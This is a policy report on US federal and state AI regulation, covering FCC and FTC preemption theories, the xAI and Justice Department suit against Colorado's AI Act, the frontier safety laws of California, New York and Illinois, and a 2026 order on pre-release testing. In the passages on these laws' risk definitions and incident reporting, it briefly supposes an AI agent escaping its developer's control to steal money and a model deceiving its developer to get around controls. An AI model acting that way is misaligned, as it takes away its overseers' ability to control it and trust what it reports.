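In September 2025, before Trump signed his order, the FCC opened an inquiry into state and local rules that slow the building of wired networks. It also asked whether it should eventually look at laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" in the same way. Such an inquiry gathers information but does not propose a rule. The legal blog Regulatory Oversight reports that the FCC asked commenters for "legal theories" to support its authority and for "specific examples" of state AI rules that get in providers' way, which suggests that it did not yet have a settled theory.

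It had in mind the authority in Section 253 of the Communications Act. *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (Route Fifty, 2025) reports that Brendan Carr, the FCC's chair, said the Act lets the agency override state and local rules that "effectively prohibit the provision of telecom services", and that some experts doubted this covered AI. Section 253 might apply if a state banned phone companies from using AI to route traffic around a failed cable, and the ban made service impossible to provide. INCOMPAS, a trade association for internet and telecom companies, said the FCC should consider protecting the use of AI for network management, fraud prevention and automating permits. The US Chamber of Commerce also supported the inquiry.

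Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, including the Republicans from Tennessee and Utah. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026) reports that they said Section 253 could not apply to state oversight of software decisions unless the FCC "was prepared to regulate the entire economy". The state AI laws they listed dealt with matters such as rent-setting and consumer scams. Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* reports that they denied any of these laws was "remotely related" to limiting telecom networks. Section 253 also preserves even-handed state rules that protect public safety and consumers' rights, which would help a state defend most AI laws even if the FCC could show that they affected a network.

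### The disclosure standard and *Mozilla*

Trump asked the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models, which would reach much further than Section 253. Carr promised to open a proceeding on it and said, according to FedScoop, "We're open-minded on where that goes." The FCC is not known to have issued a notice opening the proceeding, and it has no deadline without the Commerce list.

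In January 2026 Carr likened the plan to the light regulation of the early internet, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CES2026* (2026). The FCC has tried to impose a light approach on the states before, and lost. In December 2017, with Carr voting in favour, it gave up most of its power over broadband companies by reclassifying their service, dropped its net neutrality rules, and barred states from adopting their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) the D.C. Circuit upheld the reclassification but threw out the general ban on state rules. The court reasoned that the FCC cannot preempt state rules where it has no authority to regulate, so a federal preference for leaving an industry alone does not by itself override state law.

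Under the same test, the FCC could adopt the disclosure standard only if a statute lets it require reports from AI developers. The Communications Act gives it direct power over phone companies, broadcasters, cable operators and users of radio spectrum. An AI developer is not one of these just because its customers reach a model over the internet. In January 2025, after *Loper Bright*, the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the FCC could not regulate even broadband providers as telecom carriers. The FCC's claim to regulate companies whose products only travel over broadband is weaker.

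The FCC does have power over some uses of AI. In 2024 it ruled that a statute restricting robocalls covers calls with AI-generated voices, so a disclosure rule for those calls would have a sound legal basis. Under *Mozilla*, the FCC can also still argue that a particular state law conflicts with a valid federal rule. Neither point gives it the authority to set a national disclosure standard for frontier models.

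### Which state laws are within reach

The FTC's theory mainly threatens state bias rules. Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) lists the Illinois Human Rights Act and California's employment discrimination law as possible targets besides Colorado's law. An FCC disclosure standard would instead compete with state transparency laws.

| State duty | FTC's deception theory | FCC's theories |
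|---|---|---|
| Avoid discriminatory results | Main target, if companies hide the changes they make | Little connection |
| Publish safety policies or test results | No, because no answer changes | Main target of a disclosure standard, if Congress has authorised one |
| Test models or submit to an audit | No | A disclosure standard might cover reports of the results, but not the testing itself |
| Limit AI in running telecom networks | No | Possible under Section 253 |

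The FTC's claim would therefore not override the hypothetical state law that requires developers to publish test results ten days before release, because publication gives users more information about a model without changing its answers.

Safeguards are harder to assess. When a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the user can see the refusal, so it is hard to call it deceptive. The FTC also said it would not object to blocking content that the First Amendment clearly does not protect, or to limits that prevent cyberattacks. But a developer might have its model give subtly wrong instructions for growing a pathogen, so that an attacker would waste months. That would be deliberate, hidden steering away from accuracy, and biological weapons are not among the exceptions that law firms have reported. PPC Land notes that the FTC did not say where routine safety training ends and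 forbidden steering begins. The FTC would be unlikely to sue over false instructions for growing anthrax, but a developer relying on the draft's wording could not be sure.

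## The Colorado lawsuits

Colorado's AI Act was the only state law Trump criticised by name in his December 2025 order, and the FTC later used it as its main example. It is also the only state AI law that the Justice Department is known to have challenged in court. Colorado replaced the Act in May 2026, before it took effect and before any judge had ruled on it.

### What the 2024 Act required

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the Act, Senate Bill 24-205, on 17 May 2024. It applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or are a substantial factor in one. These included decisions about education, jobs, loans, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

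The Act put duties on developers, who build AI systems, and on deployers, who use them. Suppose a software company sold a large Denver employer a system that ranks job applicants. The company would have had to take reasonable care to protect applicants from foreseeable "algorithmic discrimination", which the Act defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on traits such as race, sex, age or disability. It would also have had to:

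- tell the employer how it had tested the system for bias and what it had done to reduce it;
- publish a summary of how it managed the risk;
- report to the state attorney general within 90 days of discovering that the system had probably discriminated.

The employer would have had its own duty of care, and would have had to run a risk management programme and complete annual impact assessments. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act.

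Polis signed the Act "with reservations", objecting that it regulated the results of AI systems "regardless of intent". Within a month he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, had promised to revise it. The Act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In May 2025 Polis and Weiser asked legislators to wait until January 2027, and that August Weiser, whose office would have to enforce the Act, called it "really problematic". In a special session, legislators then delayed the Act to 30 June 2026 but changed nothing else.

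### xAI and the Justice Department go to court

xAI sued Weiser in the federal district court in Colorado on 9 April 2026. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes six constitutional claims and asks the court to declare the Act unconstitutional and bar Weiser from enforcing it against the company.

On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, he relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which lets the federal government intervene in any equal protection case that the Attorney General certifies as important to the public. This may explain why the Justice Department (2026) relied on the Equal Protection Clause in its announcement, although Trump had suggested that the task force invoke interstate commerce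 or preemption. xAI did not argue preemption either.

Weiser did not oppose the intervention, and his office declined to comment, according to Mekelburg's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*. All the parties then asked for a pause because legislators might change the Act. On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung barred Weiser from investigating or penalising violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban on enforcement. The bar also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* explained that Weiser cannot penalise violations from that period later.

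Weiser has not filed an answer to either complaint. The replies given below are those that the Act's wording and earlier cases would support.

### Is building a model speech?

xAI argues that developing a model is a form of expression. Its engineers choose the training text, reward some answers over others and write standing instructions for Grok, and the Supreme Court has protected similar choices by video game makers and social media companies. To avoid unequal results, xAI says, it would have to retrain or constrain Grok, and so change its message. It adds that Colorado took sides, because the Act covered only certain subjects, such as hiring, and exempted efforts to increase diversity. A law that favours a viewpoint survives only if it is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and xAI says existing discrimination laws are a less restrictive way.

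A judge could accept that Grok's answer to a political question is speech and still treat its ranking of job applicants as part of a hiring decision, which governments have long regulated. An employer cannot defend a discriminatory hiring test by arguing that its questions are speech. The precedent on social media is also less settled than xAI suggests. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a concurring opinion whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decision to an AI model.

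xAI may also have exaggerated how much of Grok it would need to change. The duty of care covered risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses". xAI's consumer terms already forbid customers to use Grok for automated decisions about jobs, loans or housing, and it could have put the same ban in its business contracts. That would have been costly, though, because it is seeking customers in finance, insurance and housing.

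The second speech claim challenges the disclosure requirements. It matters more to other states because their frontier safety laws also require developers to publish information. Courts are lenient toward laws that make businesses disclose "purely factual" and "uncontroversial" information, such as calorie counts on menus. xAI argues that this leniency applies only to advertising, and that an account of how a company reduces bias is neither factual nor uncontroversial, since researchers use dozens of competing measures of fairness. Colorado could reply that a list of the tests a company ran is factual even if experts disagree about which tests are best.

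xAI also argued that Colorado did not need the disclosures because developers and academics already publish much the same information. This helps the state in one respect, since it suggests that the burden on developers would be small. A similar claim has already failed at an early stage in California, where a judge refused to block AB 2013, a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. xAI's appeal was pending when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* appeared.

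### Commerce outside Colorado

The dormant Commerce Clause limits state laws that burden interstate commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. Courts infer these limits from Congress's constitutional power to regulate that commerce.

xAI first argues that Colorado regulated transactions in other states. The Act protected Colorado residents wherever they were. If a resident fell ill in another state and a clinic there used Grok to decide on treatment, xAI could have been liable in Colorado, although it built Grok in California and has no Colorado office. NetChoice, a technology trade group, supports xAI on this point and on speech.

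xAI's main obstacle is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which concerned California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions. California imports almost all its pork, so the producers argued that the ban in practice governed farms elsewhere. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws with such effects. xAI relies on a footnote in which the Court set apart laws that "directly regulated out-of-state transactions by those with no connection to the State". But the Act applied only to developers doing business in Colorado, and xAI concedes that it has many registered users there. The clinic example is xAI's strongest, but a judge could read the Act to exclude such decisions and leave the rest in force.

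xAI's fallback is the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law that treats local and outside companies alike still fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. xAI says it would have to change Grok for the whole country to satisfy one state, while Colorado had produced no evidence that AI systems discriminate. The justices disagreed in *Ross* about how to apply this test, but five of them rejected the producers' claim. xAI has not put a figure on the cost of retraining, and Colorado could point out that protecting residents from discrimination is a substantial benefit even if it is hard to price.

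### Vagueness and equal protection

A law must give fair notice of what it forbids. xAI argues that nobody could tell from the Act what counted as "reasonable care" or how far back "historical discrimination" went, so Weiser, who was responsible for writing the rules and was the Act's only enforcer, could punish whomever he chose. The complaint about "reasonable care" is weak because courts have applied that standard in negligence cases for generations. The objection to "historical discrimination" is stronger, but Weiser had not yet issued rules that might have clarified the term.

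Both plaintiffs made the equal protection claim. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A government that treats people differently by race must have a compelling reason, even if it means well. The Supreme Court applied this rule to university admissions in 2023.
2. The Act made companies responsible for unequal results, whether or not they intended them.
3. Companies that feared liability would adjust their systems until the results for different groups were closer, which means taking race into account. The Justice Department warned that "demographic calibration" would become the standard for compliance.
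4. The Act exempted systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Companies could therefore use race safely for a purpose the state favoured.
5. Colorado cited no specific past discrimination that could justify this.

The state could reply that it did not order anyone to use race, since a company can often narrow a gap by other means, such as dropping postcodes. The exemption permitted things like advertising a job at more colleges, and leaving private companies free to recruit widely does not classify people by race. But the exemption was the Act's most vulnerable provision because it singled out one purpose for protection.

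The argument about unequal results also matters beyond Colorado, because a ruling that liability for disparate impact unlawfully pushes companies towards racial balancing would threaten federal employment law. Justice Antonin Scalia predicted in 2009 that the Supreme Court would eventually have to face this conflict, but it has not yet done so.

### The law that replaced it

Legislators passed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, in the last days of their session, and Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. He called it "a model for the rest of the country", according to The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation*. Morrison Foerster (2026) confirmed that the 2024 Act will never take effect.

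The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It also drops the requirements for risk management programmes and impact assessments, which Marmor, Serafino and Sisto counted among the old Act's most burdensome (*Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, 2026).

| | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
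|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "High-risk" AI systems that are a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Automated tools that process personal data and "materially influence" a consequential decision |
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No separate duty |
| Risk programmes and annual impact assessments | Required | Dropped |
| Exemption for increasing diversity | Yes | Dropped |
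| Disclosure | Detailed accounts of discrimination risks and how companies reduced them | Narrower notices and documentation |
| Start date | 1 February 2026, then 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Companies remain liable for discrimination. Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* reports that the new law voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of such tools. In the hiring example, the software company could not use its contract to pass its share of the liability to the employer. Broadband Breakfast reported that EPIC still criticised the replacement law for removing "many important safety and testing requirements".

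### Why Colorado changed its law

The Act was gone five weeks after xAI sued, but the effort to change it began before the lawsuit. Polis had wanted changes since the day he signed it, 19 months before Trump's order. On 17 March 2026, three weeks before xAI sued, a working group that he convened published a draft that removed the duty to reduce algorithmic discrimination and narrowed the disclosures.

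Federal pressure probably affected the timing. No legislator had introduced the working group's draft when xAI sued, and earlier attempts to revise the Act had stalled. With the session about to end and the Act due to take effect in June, the two complaints gave legislators another reason to agree on a revision. The threat to broadband money seems to have mattered less than it did in Missouri. Weiser had said in December 2025 that he would challenge Trump's order if the administration withheld funds over the Act.

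### What remains of the case

By mid-November 2026 the only new entry on the docket since April was a lawyer's withdrawal. xAI has until 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules for the new law to request an injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Shifts Oversight to Decision-Level Disclosure*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, gives 1 January 2027 as Weiser's deadline for adopting the rules, which would put xAI's deadline at 29 January. The new law can take effect in the meantime, but Chung's order would still block penalties for violations until two weeks after a ruling.

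xAI would have to rebuild much of its case. The claim that Colorado forces it to change Grok's answers is harder to make without the duty to prevent discrimination, and the equal protection claim has lost the diversity exemption. The objection to compelled disclosure could survive, since the new law also requires notices and documentation. If xAI drops the suit, neither side will get a ruling, and other states will have no precedent to follow or fear.

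### The task force's record

Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026. Bloomberg Law described the Colorado intervention as the administration's first litigation against state power over AI. The Justice Department's announcement of the intervention quoted the heads of its civil rights and civil divisions but did not mention the task force, so it is unclear how much of the work the task force did. The task force is not known to have sued or formally threatened any other state.

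On 13 October 2026 a Justice Department memorandum moved the group's work into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which the department announced on 5 November, according to the National Law Review. The old group's only job was to challenge state AI laws, while the new one has six tasks, including coordinating criminal investigations, setting enforcement priorities and advising on legislation. It will also coordinate the department's civil lawsuits over AI, which could include more cases against states, but the memorandum's list of tasks does not mention state laws. The stated concern is misuse of AI by foreign governments, international criminal groups and fraudsters.

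## State safety laws for frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for developers of frontier models. Colorado's original Act covered a much larger group, companies whose AI helped decide who got a job or a loan. The three states' laws require frontier developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report dangerous incidents, all of which are voluntary under federal policy. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

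### How the three laws came to match

California's legislators first passed SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics objected that the bill created new liability for harm from AI, required developers to build in a shutdown mechanism, and made cloud companies verify their customers' identities. Newsom then convened a group of experts, and in 2025 Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, based a new bill, SB 53, on their report. Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach". Proposals earlier in the session had included a "kill switch" and outside audits, but neither reached the final law, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

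Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that he presented it as a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, that June. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, eight days after Trump signed his order against state AI laws, but she had already negotiated changes with legislators. The amendment passed in March 2026, and she signed it on the 27th, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. The amendment replaced much of the original text with text from California's law, including the definition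 of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Illinois followed the other two states on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 and said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", Capitol News Illinois reported.

### Who must do what

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *A. 9449*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost identical definitions. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden used in 2023. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had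 revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The laws concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

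A large developer must publish a safety plan, called a framework, that covers ten listed topics. For example, the developer must explain how it decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, protects unreleased weights from theft, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. It must review the plan every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

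A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the day it releases a model, so the public has no guarantee of advance warning. The hypothetical state rule in earlier sections, which required publication ten days before release, is stricter than any of these laws. A large developer must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

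Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the duty is narrow. A "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and stole $20 million from bank accounts, but nobody was hurt, the developer would probably not have to report it. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

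| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the safety plan and audit |
| Covered models | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue test for the main duties | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
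| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Outside test before release | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Federal standard accepted instead | For incident reports only | For incident reports only, with copies to the state | For the whole Act, if the federal standard also requires audits |

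These penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up with $200 million in revenue that hid an incident would break the law without risking a fine under it. The sums are modest even for large developers, since $1 million is 0.2% of the lowest revenue that qualifies a company as one. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalties.

California and Illinois also protect employees who work on these risks and report dangers, and large developers there must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. New York's Act has no such protections, but it requires large developers to register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and disclose their main owners. That office can also write rules, including new reporting requirements.

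### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed its own safety plan and the Act's publication rules. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents, but it can require security measures such as reading them on its premises. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on its findings. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Failing to get an audit is a violation under the penalty section of the Illinois General Assembly's text.

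A developer that follows a weak plan can still pass the audit. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. Publishing the report makes leniency harder, because researchers and rival auditors can read it and criticise its methods.

Another difficulty is deciding what a good audit involves. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few such standards cover the safety of frontier models. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued in December 2026 that legislators should first define what an AI audit measures (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He suggested drawing on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

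California has started to address this problem without requiring audits. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, while SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems, CIO Dive reported. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, SB 813's author, describes it as a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and assessors will have to show suitable expertise.

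An earlier version of SB 813 would have gone further by creating a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for the assessments, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. If California's register works, it could still help developers in Illinois find a credible auditor before 2028.

### Outside tests and federal standards

None of the three laws requires an outside body, federal or private, to test a model before release. A developer's safety plan must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and its report on each new model must state how much outside evaluators were involved, even if they were not involved at all.

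The duty under state law to follow a published plan can make a voluntary test binding. If a developer promises in its plan that CAISI will examine every new model before release, then skips the test to meet a launch date, a state can fine it, even though no federal rule required the test. The risk is that companies will promise less. A developer can also drop the promise from its plan if it publishes the change and its reasons.

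California and New York can let developers follow a federal incident reporting standard instead of the state's. A state office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard violates state law if it fails to do so. A state could therefore make voluntary federal guidance enforceable against developers that chose to follow it.

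Illinois's exemption is broader, covering its whole Act, but it applies only if the federal standard also requires independent audits about as strict as the state's own. No federal rule requires such incident reports or audits, so a developer has nothing to substitute in any of the three states. Unlike SB 315, another bill before the Illinois General Assembly would have accepted certain agreements with federal agencies, which might have let developers rely on their arrangements with CAISI.

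California's law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. For example, if a defence contract barred a developer from disclosing a model's test results, the developer would not have to publish them under SB 53.

### Utah's "unfixable" bill

The clearest case of federal pressure on a frontier safety bill came in Utah, where Republicans control the legislature. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked in sales at Google, proposed HB 286, the AI Transparency Act. It used the same 10²⁶ threshold as California's law and put the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. These developers would have had to publish a safety plan, and incidents would have had to be reported to the state's AI office within 15 days. Whistleblowers would have had a right to sue, as employees who work on catastrophic risks do in California.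 The bill would have gone beyond California's law by requiring large developers to publish a child protection plan if their chatbots had a million monthly users and were foreseeably accessible to children.

The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the state Senate's Republican majority leader, that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill". Both quotations appear in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), which cites a report by The Next Web, a technology news site. HB 286 then died in the Senate, and Fiefia says he withdrew it.

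The letter arrived a month before the Commerce Department was due to publish its list of onerous laws, so the administration had not yet identified any state law as a target. The administration did not need a lawsuit or a funding decision to stop the bill. The bill's child protection plan did not save it, even though the White House had said that it would not target laws protecting children. The administration called the bill unfixable, which left Fiefia little reason to offer amendments.

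In June he beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he will enter the Senate in 2027. Primaries involve many issues, so the result does not prove that voters supported the bill, but it suggests that neither the bill's defeat nor his defiance of the White House on AI seriously hurt him with Republican voters in his district.

Fiefia plans to bring the bill back in the coming session. According to Keith, Utah legislators are also considering whether to make audits mandatory and how to avoid conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors.

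### What states asked of Congress

On 16 June 2026, 203 legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws in a House discussion draft. Broadband Breakfast reports their warning that the industry "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" against laws that Congress had not meant to displace. Fiefia also objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

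The governors were more conciliatory. On 22 November the National Governors Association asked Congress for a national framework that preserves states' authority to protect consumers, workers and children. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* describes the recommendations as a bipartisan agreement that Washington should oversee national and international risks, while states should govern the use of AI in areas they already oversee.

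This division helps defend state laws on chatbots or hiring, but it does little to defend the frontier laws. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon is a national risk by almost any definition, so Congress could reasonably take over the subject if it followed the governors' advice. Fiefia also thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He argues that Utah should act because Congress has not, and he doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within the next 12 months.

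### Which laws developers supported

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic sought amendments and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. It later endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, while OpenAI asked him to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's AI code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The law lets developers substitute compliance with federal standards only for its incident-reporting requirements.

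The political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the Assembly, as its first target when he ran for Congress. But OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the Act when Hochul signed it with the promised changes. The amendment removed the $100 million spending test, moved the text closer to California's, and gave developers until January 2027 to prepare, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

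OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's bill, Daily Herald reported. It passed the House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

The two companies' support for disclosure laws is unsurprising. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so a legal duty adds little work for them and requires less careful rivals to do the same. Their support for Illinois's audits is more significant, because the audits open their internal records to outsiders every year. This support is compatible with OpenAI's 2025 request for federal preemption, since a company can prefer one national law and still want states to copy one another until Congress passes one.

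### Is this a patchwork?

Lawyers at Skadden, a large corporate law firm, wrote that Illinois's law adds to an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) instead emphasised that the three states use "the same core regulatory template". The texts of the laws support the second description. All three list the same ten topics for the safety plan, almost word for word, so a developer could publish one plan on its website and use it in all three states. They also let a developer include its report on a new model in a longer document that it already publishes.

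The differences in incident reporting are easy to manage. A developer that learns of a critical safety incident on 3 March 2028 would have to inform New York and Illinois by 6 March and California by 18 March. The required contents are much the same, so it could send one report to all three states by 6 March. Registration adds some forms and fees, which a company with more than $500 million in revenue can handle.

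Schruers, who wants one national standard, took his best examples of conflict from other subjects, such as online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. The three frontier laws do not conflict in this way, because a developer can obey all of them by following the strictest. Illinois's audit is the only large extra cost, and it does not interfere with compliance with the other two laws.

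The objection is stronger as a prediction. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation, and starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the state's definition of a frontier model. If California raised its threshold and Illinois did not, developers would have to track two lists of covered models. A fourth state could also add a testing requirement that conflicted with the other states' laws. Because the states' penalties can accumulate, a developer that hid one incident could face a first fine of up to $1 million in each of the three states.

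So far, however, the state laws appear to be converging. New York rewrote a law it had already passed to bring it closer to California's, and Illinois copied most of both. A witness named Niedermeyer told an Illinois committee that aligned laws in the three states could "create a de facto national direction of travel", according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Two of the states also support uniform rules within their own borders. California overrides local rules adopted since 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

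## The June 2026 order and its unpublished testing framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gives the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency, a leading part in testing frontier models before release. The order lets developers decide whether an outside body tests their models, as California, New York and Illinois do. Trump had revoked Biden's reporting rules at the start of his term, but he changed course after Anthropic built a model that was unusually good at hacking.

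### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic described the model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "far ahead" of others in cybersecurity. In April 2026 it did not release the model publicly, but gave access to a select group of organisations and briefed senior officials on what it could do. The news alarmed governments, banks and utility companies, and helped prompt the White House to consider a formal review process, according to *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026).

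A bank that can use a model like this to search its own systems before criminals have anything comparable has time to repair the flaws it finds. If everyone gets the model on the same day, an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the bank has not yet fixed. Anthropic restricted its release for this reason, and the White House began drawing up plans based on the same reasoning.

Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on those plans in late April. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reported that some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models without any power to block them. The White House's cyber office was also working on a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The order kept the first-access idea but not the Pentagon plan.

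### The signing that Trump called off

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May. Lawfare reported that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of" the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he said, according to The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*.

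According to Lawfare, David Sacks, who had already left his White House post, called Trump that morning without officials' knowledge and "derailed" the signing. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, and quoted a source who dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) described Zuckerberg as playing a key role alongside Sacks.

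The industry was divided over the order. SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026), citing Politico, listed Musk among the opponents and OpenAI among the supporters. Musk's company xAI had agreed two weeks earlier to let CAISI test its unreleased models, so he probably did not object to federal testing itself.

The lobbying firm BGR compared the May draft with the order that Trump signed privately on 2 June. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer could share it with trusted partners. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30. The only other notable change added the Commerce Secretary to the list of people to consult. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had "won the battle" over delay but lost the war,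 because Trump signed "practically the same document". Cooksey added that the industry still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

The Daily Signal's sources described a somewhat different draft, in which National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross would have designed the framework. Under the signed order, he is one of several officials the lead agencies must consult. More than one version may have circulated in May, and the White House has not published any of them.

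### Section 3: the benchmark, the window and the partners

The testing provisions are all in section 3 of the signed order. The lead agencies are the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Trump gave them 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a test and a framework for using it. They had to consult both Cairncross and Trump's science adviser, as well as the Commerce Department through NIST.

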